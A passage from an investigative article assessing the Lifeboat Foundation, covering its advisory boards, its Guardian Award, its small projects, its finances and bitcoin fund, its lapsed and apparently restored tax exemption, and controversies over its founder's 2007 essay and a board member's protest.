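Some members have done work for the foundation. Several wrote AIShield, and others, including Brin, wrote for the blog in its early years. Paul Spiegel, a lawyer who campaigns for longer lifespans, is a legal adviser to Lifeboat according to his Lifespan Research Institute biography, though that could just mean he sits on Lifeboat's Legal Board.

The members' general mailing list gives a better idea of how active the rest are. Klien set it up so that people on different boards could talk to each other. In late 2025 it had 40 conversations. The latest 30 went back to July 2019 and contained a total of 86 messages, from boards with some 3,000 members.

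Most of the 30 conversations were announcements, and 16 of the 30 got no reply. Members advertised a magazine, a survey, a space conference, webinars on cryonics and a 15% discount on flights to a longevity summit in Africa. One invited member asked who would pay for his travel to the summit. Victor Motti, who writes about the future of the planet, started 11 of the conversations, mostly to share his own work.

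The two longest conversations, with 22 and 15 messages, were both about AI. One began with a recording of a panel on AI as the next major evolutionary transition, and the other with some films about AI by the futurist Gerd Leonhard. So members will discuss AI when somebody raises it. But in February 2023 a member asked whether the foundation had "any sizable constituencies" that saw the benefit of thinking about strategies for human survival, and nobody answered.

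The list doesn't include all discussion, since many boards have their own forums and members can write to Klien directly. Still, it is weak evidence that the boards work as a think tank. If a few dozen experts in different fields regularly used the boards to compare risks, some of that discussion should have appeared on the list, the one place where all the boards meet.

Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go* originally named J. R. Willett, a cryptocurrency founder, as a donor. Protos removed his name after he said that he was a member but had never donated. The foundation's list credits him with a gift of less than $5, which he may have forgotten.

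### The Guardian Award

Every year the foundation gives its Guardian Award to a scientist or public figure who has warned of future dangers and encouraged measures to prevent them. Rees won in 2004 for *Our Final Hour*, and Kurzweil won in 2005. Both are board members. Lifeboat Foundation's *Baron Martin Rees* says that Rees "continues to serve" on the Scientific Advisory Board, but its very long account of his career doesn't mention anything he has done there.

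Much like the boards, the award links the foundation to famous people and requires little from either side. It can also go to people who have not joined the boards. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who won in 2023, and Jennifer Doudna, a joint winner in 2024, are both Nobel laureates, but Klien's biography does not include either of them among the boards' laureates.

Some choices fit the award's purpose well. Hinton had become one of the best-known people warning about AI. Doudna helped invent the gene-editing method CRISPR and has worried publicly about its misuse, describing a dream in which Hitler wanted her to explain it to him. She shared the award with Steve Mann, an inventor of wearable computers who promotes "sousveillance", in which ordinary citizens do the watching instead of governments. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2024 Guardian Award Winners bring Sousveillance and Ethical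 Gene Editing to Humanity* connects his idea to the foundation's SecurityPreserver program, which proposes to use both surveillance and sousveillance to find terrorists before they attack.

The 2022 award, which went jointly to Jerome Glenn and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, was harder to justify. Glenn, who runs a think tank called the Millennium Project, was an obvious candidate because he had called for a United Nations office to coordinate research on preventing human extinction. To include Zelenskyy, the foundation had to distinguish "world existential risks" from "country existential risks" (Lifeboat Foundation, *2022 Guardian Award*). Russia's invasion threatened Ukraine's existence as a state, but that is not an existential risk in Bostrom's sense or in the foundation's own narrower one. The foundation seems to have widened the term so that it could honour someone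 so famous.

Glenn's organization, the Millennium Project, announced the award on 2 January 2023 in *Lifeboat Foundation Guardian Award 2022 shared by Glenn and Zelenskyy* (2023), which drew on the foundation's press release. It is unclear whether Zelenskyy or Hinton ever responded. The foundation's page on the 2024 winners, Hinton and Doudna, includes no comment from either on the award, and its quotations from Doudna come from her book and a New Yorker profile. On the same page, the foundation points out that Hinton won his Nobel Prize within a year of winning "our prestigious award".

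In December 2025 the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) gave the award to Roman Yampolskiy, whom it credits with coining the term "AI safety" in 2011. It praised him for saying that AI would have a major impact on society within two years.

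## Results, money and reputation among AI safety groups

Apart from its boards and its award, the Lifeboat Foundation has finished only a few projects, mostly related to space or science fiction. It has also helped pay for conferences and papers, although details of those are harder to find.

### Projects and press coverage

The foundation's most ambitious step was to absorb the Alliance to Rescue Civilization in 2007. The journalist William E. Burrows and the biochemist Robert Shapiro had founded the alliance to create a backup of civilisation on the Moon. A base there would preserve as much of the sciences and arts as possible, and its inhabitants could resettle the Earth after a worldwide war or disaster.

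The Alliance's proposed base suits the foundation's purpose better than most of what the blog covers, because few other plans would help even if everyone on Earth died. But the foundation's budget at the time was about $50,000 a year. The Alliance had proposed the base as an alternative to NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, which suggests it would have needed far more money than that.

The foundation finished some smaller projects. In 2013 it presented the $1,000 "Lifeboat to the Stars" award for recent science fiction that helped readers understand the benefits and difficulties of interstellar travel. It published *Visions of the Future*, an anthology of futurist writing and science fiction, in 2015, and the Financial Times reviewed the book in January 2016. In 2018 it paid for the group Teachers in Space to fly school experiments on Perlan II, a glider designed to reach the edge of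 space. The experiments flew in 3D-printed CubeSats, small box-shaped frames that many satellite builders use.

A charity with one full-time worker could reasonably be pleased with these modest achievements, but they are only loosely connected to existential risk. An anthology may lead some readers to think about human extinction for the first time, while a school experiment on a glider mainly teaches engineering. None of them is about making AI safe, where the foundation has little to show beyond AIShield and the chatbot.

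The best-known press coverage of the foundation is by the journalist Ashlee Vance, in The New York Times in July 2010. Vance quoted Sonia Arrison, a writer on one of the foundation's boards, calling it "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". Arrison may not have meant this as a criticism. A website that raises money for people doing useful work could do a lot of good, but only if it passes on enough of the money.

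Vance wrote about the foundation again in Bloomberg Businessweek in December 2011, reporting that it had raised over $500,000 in total and had spent most of it on "supporting conferences and publishing papers". Vance wrote that it was "unclear how far along any of these projects is", referring to the shields and other programs.

The same article covered the Singularity Institute, and its description of belief in the Singularity as a "nerd rapture" annoyed readers on the forum for people worried about AI risk. One of them was surprised by how respectfully the article later treated the institute, and thought the institute was establishing itself as the "respectable, sane, not-Ray-Kurzweil version" of existential risk advocacy. Lifeboat, by contrast, had Kurzweil on its board.

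### Where the money went

The foundation's tax filings for 2007 to 2009 showed budgets of around $50,000 a year and heavy spending on publishing, without specifying what it published. In 2010 it received about $36,000 in donations. It paid $25,000 of this to independent contractors, $6,500 in rent and $4,000 in miscellaneous expenses, and spent only about $100 on printing. Two of the three accomplishments it listed for the year were its website design, which cost $4,000, and some educational videos, which cost $600. It ended the year with about $10,000 in savings.

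Klien reported working 60 hours a week without pay in 2010. In 2011 the foundation paid him $29,800, about 60% of its $50,200 revenue. The salary was still small, at less than $10 an hour if he worked the same hours as in 2010. The more serious problem for donors is that the foundation had little left for anything else. It reported paying contractors $32,500 that year, probably including Klien's pay, which left less than $18,000 for rent and every program.

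These figures support only half of what Vance reported. Budgets of $50,000 a year would add up to roughly $500,000 by the end of 2011. But contractors and rent took $31,500 of the 2010 donations, so most of that year's spending could have gone to conferences and papers only if the contractors worked on them. The claim that most of the money went to conferences and papers is more plausible for the years before 2010, when publishing costs were high.

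### The bitcoin fund

The foundation began raising money in bitcoin in 2013. That April, Fast Company reported that the foundation had $72,000 in bitcoin gifts and pledges and hoped the currency would protect it from events like the banking crisis in Cyprus, where large depositors had just lost part of their savings.

By September the fund stood at nearly $100,000, thanks to a pledge of 500 bitcoins from the internet entrepreneur Brian Cartmell, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund nears one hundred thousand dollars* (2013). Cartmell had promised to match the next 500 bitcoins that other people gave. Two months later, Lifeboat Foundation's *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars* (2013) reported the fund's new value and credited the same pledge. The price of a bitcoin had risen about sixfold over those two months, so the fund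 could have grown that much without any new donations.

In the November release, the Lifeboat Foundation justified the fund by pointing out that the US dollar had lost 97% of its value since it was first issued, and the yen 99.95%. Those losses took more than a century, but a small charity with monthly rent to pay is more concerned with what its money will be worth next year. By that standard bitcoin was a bad choice, since it lost about three quarters of its value over the next fourteen months.

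Bitcoin was a very good investment for anyone who held on to it. Protos traced the foundation's published cryptocurrency addresses and found that it had received over 1,100 bitcoins and 190 ether. When bitcoin first passed $10,000 in late 2017, 1,100 bitcoins would have been worth $11 million. Selling a tenth of them at that price would have paid for about twenty years of spending at the foundation's 2011 rate.

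It is unclear whether the foundation kept its coins. Protos reported in one article that the addresses then listed were almost empty and that nobody knew what had happened to the money, but wrote in a later one that the foundation still had significant holdings. Both could be true if the foundation had moved the coins to addresses it does not publish. Some coins went to exchanges such as Coinbase and Bitfinex, where an owner can sell or store them. None of this is evidence that anyone misused the money, but a charity that advertises an endowment should be able to tell donors how large it is.

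The foundation said the fund would support cryptography projects, because a society like the one in George Orwell's *1984* could give a government powers that might threaten humanity's existence. But on its *Bitcoin Endowment Fund* page, the foundation also asks visitors for suggestions on how to spend the money, so it seems to have collected the coins before it chose a particular project. Protos found no public evidence of progress on the shields either.

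Gifts from well-known futurists have become rare, and Protos found that most of the listed donors are now businesses, including divorce lawyers, casinos and cannabis dispensaries. They presumably pay for a link from the foundation's website, which can raise their sites in search results. If so, the blog's size may help bring in money even when few people read it, because links from large, long-established sites tend to count for more in search rankings.

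### Tax status

The foundation describes itself as a 501(c)(3) organisation, a type of US charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Protos reported that the foundation had last filed paperwork in 2016 and had been on the automatic revocation list of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) since 2020. These dates are consistent with the rule that an organisation automatically loses its tax exemption after failing to file for three years in a row.

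Despite this, the foundation continued to tell donors that their gifts were tax-deductible "to the fullest extent of the law". The phrase is technically true even if the law allows no deduction, but few donors would read it that way. According to the IRS, a charity that loses its tax-exempt status cannot receive tax-deductible contributions and has to reapply to regain it.

Gudsy, a directory of US nonprofits, lists the Lifeboat Foundation as a 501(c)(3) organisation to which donations are deductible, with a ruling date of August 2024. The most likely explanation is that the foundation lost its tax exemption in 2020 and regained it four years later. Its presence on the IRS's revocation list does not rule this out, because the IRS leaves reinstated organisations on the list and adds the date of reinstatement. Gudsy is not an official register, and only the IRS's own record could settle the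 question.

That record would also matter to anyone who gave between 2020 and 2024. According to the IRS, an organisation can request retroactive reinstatement when it applies, and a donor's deduction from those years may depend on whether the foundation requested and received it. Renewed exemption would not necessarily lead the foundation to disclose more about the bitcoins, because charities that normally take in $50,000 a year or less can file a short electronic notice that contains no accounts.

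### The "Religion of Science" essay

Other critics have questioned the foundation's real purpose. On 13 August 2007 Pamela Geller, an American blogger known for campaigning against Islam, published an essay on her site under Klien's name. It described science as a religion that would soon be capable of "mass human sacrifice" because technological progress keeps accelerating. It also claimed that no extraterrestrial civilisation had yet survived this "Religion of Science".

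The essay relied on the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. If you are equally likely to be anywhere in the birth order of all humans, past and future, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5%. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so with 95% confidence the total will be less than 20 times that, or 2 trillion. A species that spread across the galaxy would soon exceed this number, which implies that humanity probably won't spread that far.

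Many philosophers reject the first step, because people know a lot about when they live and have no obvious reason to treat themselves as a random draw from all of history. The essay also concluded that the Earth must have the most technologically advanced civilisation that humanity could know about. The calculation concerns only humans, so that conclusion would need a separate argument about other species.

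The essay's remedy, self-sustaining colonies in space and elsewhere, also fits the doomsday argument badly. If the colonies grew, they would produce the enormous future population that the argument makes improbable. To be consistent with the argument, they would have to stay small, which may be why the essay's hope was only to save "at least SOME people".

In the most damaging passage, at the end, the writer said he had built the foundation around a "Trojan Horse meme", presenting its goals in the language of the religion he distrusted so that it could attract resources. His example was the mission statement, which begins by promising to encourage scientific advancements.

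Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, used this essay to argue against the foundation in 2011. He portrayed Klien as using the foundation to promote a neoconservative political agenda, and cited the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that tracks extremists. He also called the foundation "spectacularly ineffectual", with a discussion list where a few people sometimes argued and boards where, as far as he could see, nothing happened. He added that it was perhaps very effective at raising money and giving its founder a high profile.

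Readers on the AI risk forum disagreed about how much of this to believe. One objected that whoever posted a link to the article had confused Klien with the foundation. Another replied that Klien was its founder and president, and that Loosemore had criticised the foundation separately. A third distrusted the Southern Poverty Law Center and stopped taking the article seriously when Loosemore relied on it.

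Some doubted that Klien had written the Trojan horse passage. One reader had found a 2007 article on Geller's blog in which Klien discussed the "Religion of Science" without mentioning Trojan horses, and wondered whether Geller had altered Klien's text. Another argued that nobody sensible would openly call their own plan a Trojan horse. Neither Klien nor Geller joined the discussion to clarify.

Klien probably wrote the passage. A copy archived in January 2008 includes it, so nobody added it in response to the later controversy. Geller could have changed the essay before or soon after publishing it, but the passage follows naturally from the rest, and it would be odd for her to invent an embarrassing confession for a writer whose views she was promoting.

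Even so, the essay is better evidence of how Klien thought about fundraising in 2007 than of a hidden program. The foundation warns in its mission statement that new technologies could be disastrous and has openly promoted space colonies for years. If its encouragement of science were only a disguise, it is hard to see why it would pay for school experiments or fill its blog with cheerful research news. One forum reader who strongly disliked both Klien and Geller also saw no "real anti-science agenda".

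Another reader said that the article had not raised any real worry about secret motives, but found the essay self-indulgent and melodramatic, and doubted that such writing would attract people who could help. This reader wanted to know how effective the foundation was at reducing existential risk. That is a better question than who wrote one paragraph in 2007, and Loosemore's remarks about inactive boards help answer it more than his political case does. The lack of activity on the members' mailing list suggests that he was largely right about the boards.

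### Bentham's protest

Geller was also a member of the foundation. In 2015 Harry J. Bentham, a writer on its futurist board, complained on Beliefnet, a religion website, that her inclusion was damaging the credibility of the foundation and its members. He had seen a call for members to resign and boycott the foundation. He argued that people who regard Islam as a threat to civilisation cannot help steer humanity away from disaster, because they create the conflicts that a futurist should want to prevent.

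Bentham did not resign. He said the foundation was entitled to its own views and that he did not attack people for their personal politics, but he thought it might be necessary to call on Klien to remove Geller. It is unclear whether Klien ever removed Geller.

Bentham's protest complicates the objection that people lose nothing by joining a board. Members gain prestige from one another, but Bentham had discovered that they can also lose it through one another, because a member who joins for the Nobel laureates has no control over who joins next.

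Bentham had a low opinion of the foundation's work. He wrote that it had not produced "any useful research" and that some of its warnings about existential risk and nuclear terrorism resembled neoconservative fiction. But he conceded that it was somewhat useful, because he had met "some very useful contacts" through it. He named one, J. M. Porup, a satirical novelist who took part in the Mont Order, a literary circle that Bentham was helping to build. Such contacts are a benefit of membership, but they mostly served Bentham's own projects. He evidently remained interested in the foundation, since he reviewed *Visions of the Future* for H+ Magazine the following year.

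### Present standing

Most of these judgments are more than ten years old. The foundation has stayed active since, and Protos took its frequent announcements about members as a sign that it had not been abandoned. It can still name well-known AI researchers as award winners, as it did with Hinton and Yampolskiy. The award has also been useful to people in other fields, and recent academic books on planetary defence and space sustainability mention it.

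Lists of AI safety organisations are an imperfect guide to Lifeboat's standing. People usually compile them for readers who want a job, a grant or somewhere to donate, as with the careers list whose maintainer accepted a complaint about Lifeboat. A group with almost no staff and no regular grants has little to offer those readers, even if it introduces some people to the subject or to a few useful contacts.

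The Future of Life Institute is a more informative comparison because Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn belong to both it and Lifeboat. The organisations also share a donor in Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, whom Protos named among Lifeboat's supporters. In 2021 Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Future of Life Institute has used its money to hire staff who make grants, lobby governments and grade AI companies on safety. Its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, gathered tens of thousands of signatures and made AI risk front-page news. Signing the letter took even less effort than joining one of Lifeboat's advisory boards, but the signatures supported a specific demand to companies and governments. Lifeboat has rarely asked its thousands of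 board members to endorse anything in particular.

Lifeboat could not match the institute's grants or lobbying on $50,000 a year, but it could come much closer to matching the institute's newsletter, which picks a few developments in AI and explains why they matter. Such a newsletter takes a good editor and a few days a month, and Lifeboat's contributors already find plenty of articles.
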